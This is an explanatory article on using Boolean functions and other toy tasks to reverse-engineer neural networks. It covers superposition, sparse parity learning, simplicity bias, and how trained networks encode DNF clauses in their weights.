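# Boolean functions and other toy tasks as testbeds for reverse-engineering neural networks

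## What is a toy model, and what is it used for in interpretability?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, chooses those numbers, so the program can work very well without anyone having written down how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain what such networks compute. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of this research, tries to identify the steps a network carries out and which of its parts carry them out. A toy model is a network or a set of training data (often both) that researchers have kept simple enough to study closely. Many toy models use Boolean functions, which give 0 or 1 for every string of n zeros and ones, because a researcher can write down the right answer for every input before training starts.

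In *Neural Networks*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) trace neural networks to the McCulloch-Pitts neuron of 1943, a simplified model of a biological neuron described in terms of propositional logic. According to *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on toy models in neuroscience, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used models with one to three neurons between input and output to show how circuits could carry out logical functions, such as detecting that one input is active and another is not.

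### One neuron that computes AND

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In the work discussed here, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from a small example. A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which equals x1 AND x2 when x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1.

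| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | after ReLU | x1 AND x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU changes only the first row, but the neuron needs it. Without the ReLU, a weighted sum that gives 0 in the first three rows must have a bias of 0 and both weights 0, so it gives 0 in the last row too. Other weights also work. A neuron with weights of 2 and 2 and a bias of −3 gives the same four answers, but the two versions can give different outputs on inputs that are not Boolean. At x1 = x2 = 0.9, the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.6.

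A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. If the list of inputs is a, the layer's outputs are ReLU(Wa + b), where the table W holds the neurons' weights and the list b holds their biases. These outputs, called the layer's activations, are the inputs to the next layer.

Gradient descent sets the network's weights and biases. It measures the network's error on examples, works out how fast the error would change if each weight or bias rose slightly, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the AND neuron starts with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. Its four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, but the right answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean squared error is 0.75. The error rises at a rate of 1 with each weight and 1.5 with the bias. Subtracting one tenth of each rate gives weights of 0.9 and a bias of −0.15, which lowers the error to about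 0.39. Several hundred more steps bring the weights close to 1 and 1 and the bias close to −1. A neuron that starts at 2, 2 and −3 already has zero error and does not move, so even for this simple task, the task alone does not determine which weights a researcher will find after training.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Reverse-engineering a network means using its weights and activations to work out how it computes its output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses. When a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or divide the network differently.

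The hypotheses are usually about features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes and uses later, such as "x1 and x2 are both 1" or, in a language model, "this text is in French". A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable step of the computation. The AND neuron with its two incoming weights is close to the smallest possible circuit. Neither definition is fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature and warns against committing to one too early.

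Neural networks are hard to break up into parts because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they help represent several unrelated features. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, causing some interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, f1 and f2, are each either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores only the difference h = f1 − f2. Then ReLU(h) recovers f1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f2, except when both are present, because h is then 0, as it is when both are absent. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in 0.25% of inputs, and by the paper's formula this readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best readout without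 a ReLU accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are each aligned with their own neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the features remain at right angles and do not interfere.

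### Simple networks and simple data

The term "toy model" comes from physics. *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the Ising model of a magnet, whose simplest version includes only the interactions between neighbouring atoms but still reproduces the sudden change in magnetism at a critical temperature. Physicists can simplify the model but not the data, which come from nature, whereas AI researchers can simplify both. Liu therefore defines a model as a network plus its data. Each can be simple or complex, which gives four regimes.

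Liu counts a setup as a toy if the network, the data, or both are simple. Much of the mathematical theory of machine learning deals with simple networks on simple data, since proofs need strong assumptions about both. Liu's example is a study of how sparse attention emerges in training, that is, how a network comes to draw on only a few of the items in its input. Another example is a single layer of neurons trained on a Boolean formula. Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs* project applies complex networks to simple data, pairing real language models with carefully controlled tasks. Using a simple network on complex data resembles traditional science. A researcher who suspects a symmetry in some measurements can fit a network with that symmetry built in, and a good fit is evidence that the data have it. Mainstream AI, including commercial language models, uses complex networks on complex data.

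That definition is broad, and it doesn't cover how much of the network a researcher tries to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes comprehensive analysis, which is typical of toy models, from studies of narrow behaviour in large models. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model trained on web text, is not a toy in Liu's sense, and the best-known circuit in it explains one narrow skill, choosing which of two names should complete a sentence.

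The most useful part of Liu's scheme is its advice to move between regimes in small steps, changing one thing at a time. This addresses the usual complaint about toy models, that what works in one may fail in a real model or work there for a different reason. In one project he supervised, a diffusion model (a network that generates images) showed an odd effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a small network on two-dimensional points, but nobody could tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. If the effect changes at one of these steps, the researcher at least knows which simplification to examine.

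### Three uses, and what counts as success in each

Some toy models are used to discover mechanisms. A researcher trains a small network on a task without knowing how the network will solve it, then studies the weights to find out. The standard example is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

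Researchers have not agreed on when a mechanism counts as found, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. The most demanding working standard is that an explanation correctly predicts what the network will do on new inputs and what will happen when someone alters its internal parts. Shi and colleagues put this standard at the top of a six-level scale of claims. The lowest level is the claim that the activations carry some information about a feature, which is much weaker because the network may not use that information. For a circuit, researchers commonly check that it reproduces the whole network's behaviour, leaves out nothing important and contains nothing unnecessary. Good average results can hide a poor explanation. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits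 approximated a network well over a whole dataset but badly on individual inputs.

Testing an interpretability tool requires a different kind of toy model, one whose mechanism the researcher already knows. If a program searches for circuits in a toy model with hand-set weights, researchers can compare its results with the known mechanism. They can't do this for a large language model, because nobody knows the correct answer. One common method is to silence parts of a network one at a time and observe the output. Suppose a small network computes x1 OR x2 as x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the method rates both as irrelevant, although silencing them together changes the output to 0. The Transmitter's essay describes a study that used a network with a single hidden neuron to expose the same kind of weakness. The researchers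 proposed silencing combinations of parts instead, and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

A tool succeeds in this use if it returns exactly the known circuit and does so better than some alternative that takes little compute. The Transmitter's essay argues that when a method fails in a toy, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish at scale, and this seems right for failures as basic as the one above. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a hand-made network may contain none of the polysemantic neurons that make large networks hard to read.

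Toy models can also prove or check a theory. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense (present in most inputs), the networks kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, networks with a ReLU at the output stored more than 5, while purely linear networks never did. The ReLU results were enough to show that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, because proving that something is possible takes only one clear example.

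Hänni and colleagues proved that when m is large and only a few of m inputs are 1 at once, a layer can represent the AND of every pair of inputs with small error, using far fewer neurons than one per pair. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, which takes 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. The result succeeds if the proof follows from its stated assumptions. It does not show whether gradient descent would find their construction, or whether the assumptions fit any network in use.

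A toy model that works well for one of these uses can be useless for another. A network with hand-set weights is excellent for testing interpretability methods because its mechanism is known, but it provides no evidence about which mechanisms training favours. The networks of Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur, but they only reproduce their inputs, and Hänni and colleagues object that such models involve almost no computation. A network trained on modular addition can reveal an unexpected mechanism, but tests that use it as a reference are only as reliable as the analysis that identified the mechanism.

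### From the toy to the practical model

Findings from a toy model may not hold in a practical one. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that if mechanistic explanations do not carry over between models, the field may be wasting much of its effort and should study the models of interest directly. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

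There is some direct evidence on whether findings carry over from one network to another, but it comes from similar networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports on one simple type of attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between words) in Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Among models of the same size, these heads developed in very similar ways from different random starting points. The milestones in their development also correlated across sizes, with some differences in timing. All these models share one design and one kind of data, so the result is little evidence on whether findings from a network trained on a Boolean formula would carry over to a language model.

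The choice of task can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues criticize "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick tasks because they are simple to define and study, giving a false impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Boolean functions are open to this criticism, but researchers can address it by gradually making the task harder, from a short OR of ANDs to parity (whether the number of ones is odd), and recording where an explanation or a tool stops working.

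## What kinds of Boolean function are there, and which can a network learn?

A truth table lists a Boolean function's output for every possible input. With n input bits, the table has 2^n rows, and the output in each row can independently be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. That makes 256 functions of three bits, about 4.3 billion of five bits, and about 3 × 10^38 of seven bits.

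Almost all of these functions are useless for reverse-engineering because they have no short explanation. A function of three bits can be written as a table of its eight outputs in order, from input 000 to input 111. The table 00010111 has a short explanation, which is that the output is 1 when at least two inputs are 1. Tossing a coin for each row might instead give 01001110. Describing this table in words only restates it in two halves: if x1 is 1, the output is 1 unless x2 and x3 are both 1, and if x1 is 0, the output is 1 only when x2 is 0 and x3 is 1.

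A Boolean function of five bits has a 32-bit truth table, so there are 2^32 such functions. There are fewer than 2^22 binary descriptions shorter than 22 bits, so in any fixed language fewer than one function in a thousand has a description that short. A typical random function therefore has no explanation much shorter than its table, and neither does a network that computes it. A network trained on 24 of the 32 rows of a random function also can't generalise to the rest, because 256 functions agree with those 24 rows, and on each unseen row half of them output 1. Researchers therefore choose functions from families with some structure.

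### Formulas, juntas and parities

One family consists of functions with short formulas. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause here is an AND of literals. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses, while one in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of ORs of literals. The majority of three bits is (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3) in DNF and (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3) in CNF. Every function has a DNF, because one can write a clause for each row of the truth table where the output is 1. For majority, this method gives four clauses of three literals, twice as many literals as the DNF above.

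Another family is the k-juntas, functions that depend on only k of their n variables, where k is usually much smaller than n (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). Sparse parity is a k-junta that outputs 1 when an odd number of its k chosen bits are 1.

Parity is short to describe in English but very long in DNF. Flipping any one of the k bits changes the answer, so every clause must include all k bits and therefore matches only one pattern of them. Half of the 2^k patterns have an odd number of ones, so the formula needs 2^(k−1) clauses of k literals each. That is 32 literals for four bits and 5,120 for ten.

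### The Fourier expansion

Parity becomes short again if one writes Boolean functions as polynomials. Let +1 stand for false and −1 for true. Then (1 − x1)/2 equals 1 when x1 is true and 0 when it is false, and multiplying two such terms gives the AND of two bits:

x1 AND x2 = 1/4 − x1/4 − x2/4 + x1x2/4

If −1 stands for true and 1 for false, the AND of two bits is 1 when both inputs are −1 and 0 otherwise. The parity of two bits, with its output also in the ±1 code, is the product x1x2, which is −1 when exactly one of them is true. The parity of k bits is the product of all k.

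O'Donnell and Tan prove that every function on n bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of input bits written as ±1. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion. The weight on each parity, called its Fourier coefficient, is the average over all inputs of the function times that parity, so it measures how well the two correlate. The function's degree is the number of variables in the largest parity with a nonzero coefficient.

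The expansion also gives the influence of each variable, which is the fraction of inputs on which flipping that variable changes the output. For functions with ±1 outputs, this equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all products containing the variable, a formula used in *A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (2026). For example, the AND of two bits is 1/2 + x1/2 + x2/2 − x1x2/2, so the influence of x1 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Counting directly gives the same result, since flipping x1 changes the output only when x2 is true. The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output there. Averaged over all inputs, sensitivity equals the sum of the influences.

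| Function | Inputs with output "true" | Literals in shortest DNF | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| majority of x1, x2, x3 | 1/2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) | 7/16 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| AND of four bits | 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| parity of four bits | 1/2 | 32 | 4 | 4 |

The last three functions all have degree 4, but their average sensitivity varies eightfold. This gap widens quickly with more bits. The AND and the parity of ten bits both have degree 10, but the AND has an average sensitivity of about 0.02 and the parity has one of 10. The AND is true on only one input in 1,024, so a network can be right 99.9% of the time by always answering "false", without computing anything worth explaining.

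### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Gradient descent may fail to find a function even when the network can represent it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this with sparse parity. Each input was a string of n random bits, and the network had to output the parity of k of them, with no indication of which k. The main experiments covered n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and fifteen network configurations, from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons with a sine wave as their nonlinear function. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates (the size of each training step). Small transformers also succeeded, but only when each step used 16 or more examples.

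The parity of k out of n input bits is hard to learn because two different parities agree exactly half of the time on uniformly random inputs. A guess with three of the four relevant bits right therefore scores no better than one with none right. Methods that learn only from slightly noisy correlations between guesses and the target need on the order of n^k queries, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the bits. The difficulty comes partly from the learning method, since Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations, finds a noiseless parity quickly.

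In most of the networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that the networks were not searching at random, even though the sudden drop looks like a lucky find. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when they were trained on different examples.

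Their explanation uses the Fourier expansion. For one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gradient on each weight is, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of a majority function of the inputs. The coefficient is for a product of k − 1 variables if the bit is relevant and k + 1 variables if it is irrelevant. Majority has larger coefficients on the smaller products, so the relevant weights get slightly larger gradients. The difference, of order n^(−(k−1)/2), is too small to affect accuracy at first, but it accumulates. Barak and colleagues saw this accumulation during the plateau by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Their proof for ReLU networks needs very large batches and specially chosen starting weights, so it covers only some of the cases in which training worked.

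Sparse parity is hard in this way only for some input distributions. Suppose each bit is true 10% of the time instead of 50%, so that its average in the ±1 code is 0.8. The covariance between the parity of three bits and any one of them is then 0.8² × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.23, and the covariance with any irrelevant bit is still zero, so a learner can find the relevant bits one at a time. Barak and colleagues cite several papers that made parity learnable through favourable input distributions, and they chose uniform inputs to keep it hard.

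### Staircases and leaps

A network also learns parity faster if the target contains smaller parities that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four of d input bits:

- easy: z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4
- hard: z1z2z3z4

The hard target is the parity of four bits. The easy one is a sum of four parities, which isn't strictly a Boolean function because its output ranges from −4 to 4. With d inputs, gradient descent needs about d steps to learn the easy target and d³ to learn the hard one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 inputs, that is 100 steps versus a million. In the easy case, z1 correlates with the target on its own. Once the network responds to z1, the product z1z2 provides a signal for learning z2, and so on for z3 and z4. In the hard case, the network must find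 all four variables together.

Abbe and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity they call the leap. They order the target's products so that each adds as few new variables as possible to those before it. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds, which is 1 for the easy target and 4 for the hard one. They conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, and never fewer than about d. Adding z1z2 to the hard target cuts its leap from 4 to 2 and the predicted number of steps from about d³ to about d.

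In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons learned a target on d = 100 input bits, made of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing the one before. The error fell in stages as the network found the first product in roughly d steps, the next two in about d³ each, and the last, which adds five variables, in about d⁴. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) reports a smaller test in which training got past its plateau after about d² examples when the staircase lacked one stair and about d^2.7 when it lacked two. The second target took longer, as expected, but the later conjecture predicts d and d² for these targets, so the constants and logarithms it neglects may matter a good deal at practical sizes.

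The general conjecture remains unproved. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain targets on Gaussian inputs (continuous numbers, not bits), using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. The conjecture also has known exceptions on Boolean inputs. One is z1 + z2 + z3 + z1z2z3, which has a leap of 1 but whose three variables are interchangeable. *The merged-staircase property* contrasts it with a version in which coefficients of 0.99 and 1.01 break this symmetry.

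The leap depends on which coefficients are non-zero and not on how large they are, but for ordinary formulas their size matters too. The AND of ten bits contains every product of its variables, so its leap is 1, but each coefficient apart from the constant has a size of only 1/512. In practice a network would rarely see a positive example, so the function is harder to learn than its leap suggests.

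Networks also tend to learn low-degree products when more than one function fits the training data. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) found that certain networks learn products in order of increasing degree, and it connects this to their errors on unseen data. Suppose x1 is false in every training example. A network biased toward low degree will compute its answer without x1. When x1 is true, the network is then wrong exactly where flipping x1 changes the output, so its error on inputs where x1 is true equals the influence of x1. The match did not hold in every case, and the MLP-Mixer architecture had a higher error than the influence predicted.

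### The bias towards simple functions

Some of this preference is present before training begins. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) found that networks with random weights compute functions whose truth tables are mostly 0 or mostly 1 far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. For infinitely wide networks, this bias provably grows with the number of ReLU layers.

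In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on the Boolean functions of seven bits. They drew random weights 100 million times for networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function each network computed. They estimated each function's complexity by how well its 128-entry truth table compresses. The probability that a random draw produces a given function, called the function's prior, fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

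They then tested whether the bias affects learning. In networks with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks with narrow and wide ranges of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the narrow range did much better when the target function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complex. For comparison, a learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data does no better than chance.

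The bias towards simple functions has to be strong, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity. In the narrow version, the probability of each function roughly halves with each added bit, which cancels this growth. In the wide version, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more probable than the simple ones. This experiment is good evidence that the bias matters, since it changes the bias while keeping the task and the architecture fixed. It explains less about which functions count as simple, because a compression score has no direct connection to a network's weights.

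### Networks that correspond to formulas

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) provides that connection for a special type of network. Each first-layer neuron computes one clause, and its weights can only be −1 for a negated variable, 0 for a variable not in the clause, or 1 for a variable that appears without negation. The neuron's bias is 1 minus its number of +1 weights. With inputs again coded 0 and 1, the clause "x1 AND NOT x2" becomes ReLU(x1 − x2), which equals 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The AND neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 follows the same rule. The second layer computes the OR of the clauses, and a final switch can negate the result.

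Each such network corresponds to exactly one DNF formula, apart from the order of its neurons, and has as many non-zero first-layer weights as the formula has literals. A function can have many formulas and therefore many networks. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes this study, Mingard (2025) defines a function's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. Finding that formula is NP-hard, so the measure is practical only for small functions or for families whose shortest formulas are known.

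With four input bits, 100 million random networks of this type produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Constant functions were the most common. Parities were rarer than other functions of the same DNF length, so even this measure does not fully predict the prior.

The training experiments used seven bits and 16 to 96 of the 128 inputs. The weights cannot change gradually, so the main training method proposed random changes and accepted or rejected them according to the error. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits, but never beat chance on parities of six and seven. On the seven-bit parity, more training data lowered test accuracy. A penalty on non-zero weights helped with the simpler parities, and on the four-bit parity it produced exactly the eight clauses of the shortest DNF. The study shows how a preference for small weights can become a preference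 for short formulas, but only in networks built for that purpose and trained without ordinary gradient descent. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) did use gradient methods, and also found neurons that match clauses.

### What an experimenter can set

With a DNF formula, an experimenter can set exactly the number of variables, the number and length of the clauses, how far they overlap, which variables they negate, and the distribution of the inputs. But changing one of these often changes something else. If m clauses of w unnegated variables have no variables in common, the formula is true on a fraction 1 − (1 − 2^(−w))^m of uniform inputs. With five clauses of three variables, it is true on 49% of inputs. Lengthening the clauses to five variables cuts this to 15%, and getting back to about half takes 22 clauses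 and 110 variables. A researcher who only lengthens the clauses also makes positive examples rarer, and may attribute a difficulty to clause length when it comes from rarity.

Overlap between terms can make some variables matter more than others. In (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), the shared variable has an influence of 3/4 and the other two have 1/4 each. Negation can remove a variable's correlation with the output. The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3) outputs x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. On uniform inputs, x1 is uncorrelated with the output, so a network can learn its role only in combination with x2 or x3. The formula (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2) is the parity of two bits, and neither variable alone helps predict its output on uniform inputs.

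How hard a formula is to learn can also depend heavily on how the learner gets its data. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) reviews non-neural algorithms for learning DNFs with s clauses. Leslie Valiant's original method, which uses random examples from any distribution, takes time n^O(s). Algorithms that can also query the output on inputs they choose take time poly(n) · 2^s.

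Boolean functions therefore provide many different testbeds. A tool that recovers the clauses of a short DNF with no shared variables may still fail on the hidden variable described above, and a long plateau on sparse parity with uniform inputs does not imply one on the same task with biased inputs. To compare two results, a reader needs to know the function family, the input distribution and how often the output is 1.

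## What is inside a network trained on a Boolean formula?

In the DNF networks that Mingard and colleagues designed, each first-layer neuron computes one clause. Ordinary gradient descent need not produce this arrangement. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) examined small networks that had learned Boolean formulas and found that each clause was spread over several neurons, and each neuron helped compute several clauses. A version of the paper, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

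Their central idea is the feature channel code, the set of neurons where a network combines the inputs of one feature to compute it. In a DNF formula, each clause is a feature. The variables of a clause have matching weights into the neurons of its code, so a researcher can look for the code in the weights. The analysis mainly uses the signs of the weights and biases, and it does not need recordings of the network's activations or a second network to extract features from them.

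### A code built by hand

For example, suppose a formula has twelve input bits and six clauses: x1 AND x2, x3 AND x4, and so on up to x11 AND x12. With only four hidden neurons, the network can't have one for each clause. But four neurons form six pairs, so each clause can have its own pair as its code. In the table, 1 means that both of the clause's variables have a weight of 1 into that neuron, and 0 means that both have a weight of 0.

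| Clause | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 AND x4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x5 AND x6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x7 AND x8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x9 AND x10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x11 AND x12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron has a bias of −1. The second layer adds the four activations, and the network outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5.

If x1 and x2 are 1 and the other inputs are 0, neurons 1 and 2 each compute ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The sum is 2, so the network correctly outputs 1. If x1 and x3 are 1 instead, neuron 1 again outputs 1, but neurons 2 and 3 each receive a single 1 and output 0. The sum is 1, so the network correctly outputs 0. The sums differ because x1 and x2 share two neurons, while x1 and x3 share only one.

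This network is right on every input with at most two ones, but wrong on all 160 inputs with exactly three ones from three different clauses. When x1, x3 and x5 are the ones, for example, neuron 1 computes ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, which is enough to push the sum above 1.5.

A neuron with a negative output weight can correct some of these errors. Suppose a fifth neuron has a weight of 1 for each odd-numbered variable, −1 for each even-numbered one, a bias of −2 and an output weight of −2. When only x1, x3 and x5 are 1, it outputs 1, which lowers the sum from 2 to 0. When only x1 and x2 are 1, their weights cancel and it outputs 0. This neuron corrects the 20 errors in which all three variables are odd-numbered. Correcting all 160 takes at least eight such neurons, each with a different choice of positive variables, whereas six ordinary AND neurons, one per clause, would make no errors. Sharing neurons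 in this way is therefore worthwhile only when few inputs are 1 at once.

### Sixteen inputs and sixteen neurons

In their first trained example, Adler and colleagues used a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons. It learned from 30,000 samples to compute an OR of eight two-variable ANDs in which each variable appears once. The first-layer weights form a table with one row per neuron and one column per input.

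With the columns in their original order, the table shows no obvious structure. Sorting them so that the two variables of each clause are adjacent makes the codes visible. In some rows, both weights of a clause are clearly positive, and different clauses have this pattern in different sets of rows. Sorting does not change the network, because the order of the inputs is arbitrary.

The rows fall into two groups by the sign of their second-layer weight. Adler and colleagues call a neuron with a positive second-layer weight a positive witness, because its activity counts as evidence that some clause is true. A neuron with a negative weight is a negative witness, whose activity counts as evidence that no clause is true.

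Positive witnesses alone would produce many false positives. If one carries the codes of two clauses, one variable from each clause can activate it as strongly as a complete clause does. Negative witnesses counteract this by responding to variables whose partners are missing. For a two-variable clause, they do this with a positive weight on one variable and a negative weight on the other, as in the fifth neuron above. For a four-variable clause, a negative witness typically has one positive and three negative weights. If these are 1, −1, −1 and −1, the first variable alone contributes 1, but the complete clause contributes −2, which helps keep the neuron inactive.

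Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the first-layer weights alone. The four-neuron network above shows why this is possible. Two variables in the same clause both have positive weights into two of the neurons, while any other pair shares at most one such neuron, so counting shared neurons is enough to identify the six clauses. In a trained network, negative witnesses can give unrelated variables the same sign and variables in the same clause opposite signs, so the codes must be detectable despite some false matches. Anyone who also has the second-layer weights can exclude the negative witnesses.

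This recovery is a strong check on the explanation, because 16 variables can be divided into eight pairs in 2,027,025 ways and a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to lead to the right one. But it also relies on knowing what kind of formula to look for. The AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has two positive weights and a negative bias. ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 1) has the same signs, but it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3 on the four possible inputs, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it computes OR. The signs show which variables belong together, but a researcher needs the sizes of the weights, or prior knowledge of the task, to tell how the network combines them.

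Negated variables add another ambiguity. A positive witness naturally encodes x1 AND NOT x2 with a positive weight on x1 and a negative weight on x2, but a negative witness uses the same two signs to encode x1 AND x2. When a formula contains negated variables, the sign of the output weight is therefore essential for telling the two clauses apart. Adler and colleagues extend their analysis to such formulas, to CNF formulas, and to vision.

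### How many clauses fit

If codes share neurons, a network should run out of capacity as the number of clauses grows. Adler and colleagues tested this on networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. The formulas had 2 to 64 clauses of four variables each, with ten formulas for each setting. Eight clauses are enough to use all 32 variables, so formulas with more clauses must reuse some variables. With 64 clauses, each variable appears in eight clauses on average.

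The networks began to make errors when there were about as many clauses as neurons. At about the same point, the number of all-positive patterns fell below roughly 1.5 to 2 per clause. An all-positive pattern occurs in the weight table where a positive witness has positive weights for all four variables of a clause.

A simple packing argument gives an estimate of this number. Let the network have j neurons and l inputs, and let the formula have k clauses.

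1. If about half of the neurons are positive witnesses, there are j/2 rows in which patterns can appear.
2. If about half of the weights in each row are positive, each row has l/2 positive weights.
3. Each pattern takes up four of them, so a row has room for l/8 patterns.
4. The whole table then has room for jl/16 patterns, or jl/(16k) per clause.

For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this gives 32 × 32 / (16 × 32) = 2, which is where errors begin. The estimate also fits the other two widths, because j and k cancel when there are as many clauses as neurons. That leaves l/16, which is 2 for 32 inputs.

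The same cancellation is a reason to doubt that one clause per neuron is a general rule. In the formula, the limit depends on the number of weights, and the networks of all three widths in this experiment had the same number of inputs. If errors begin at two patterns per clause, a network with 64 inputs should handle about twice as many clauses as it has neurons.

As a chance baseline, suppose each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The four weights of a clause are then all positive in one row out of 16 on average, so j/2 positive witnesses give an average of j/32 all-positive patterns per clause, however many clauses the formula has. The next table compares this baseline with the packing estimate for 32 neurons and 32 inputs.

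| Clauses | Packing estimate per clause | Random signs, per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 1 |

The estimate falls below chance when jl/(16k) is less than j/32, which happens when k is greater than 2l. A network with random weights would then contain more patterns than the estimate allows, so the estimate cannot be a strict upper limit. The third step is the weak one because it assumes that each positive weight belongs to only one pattern. When clauses share variables, the same weight can belong to the patterns of several clauses. The experiment stopped at 64 clauses, which equals 2l, so it did not reach the range where the estimate falls below chance, but it came close enough for the shared variables to matter.

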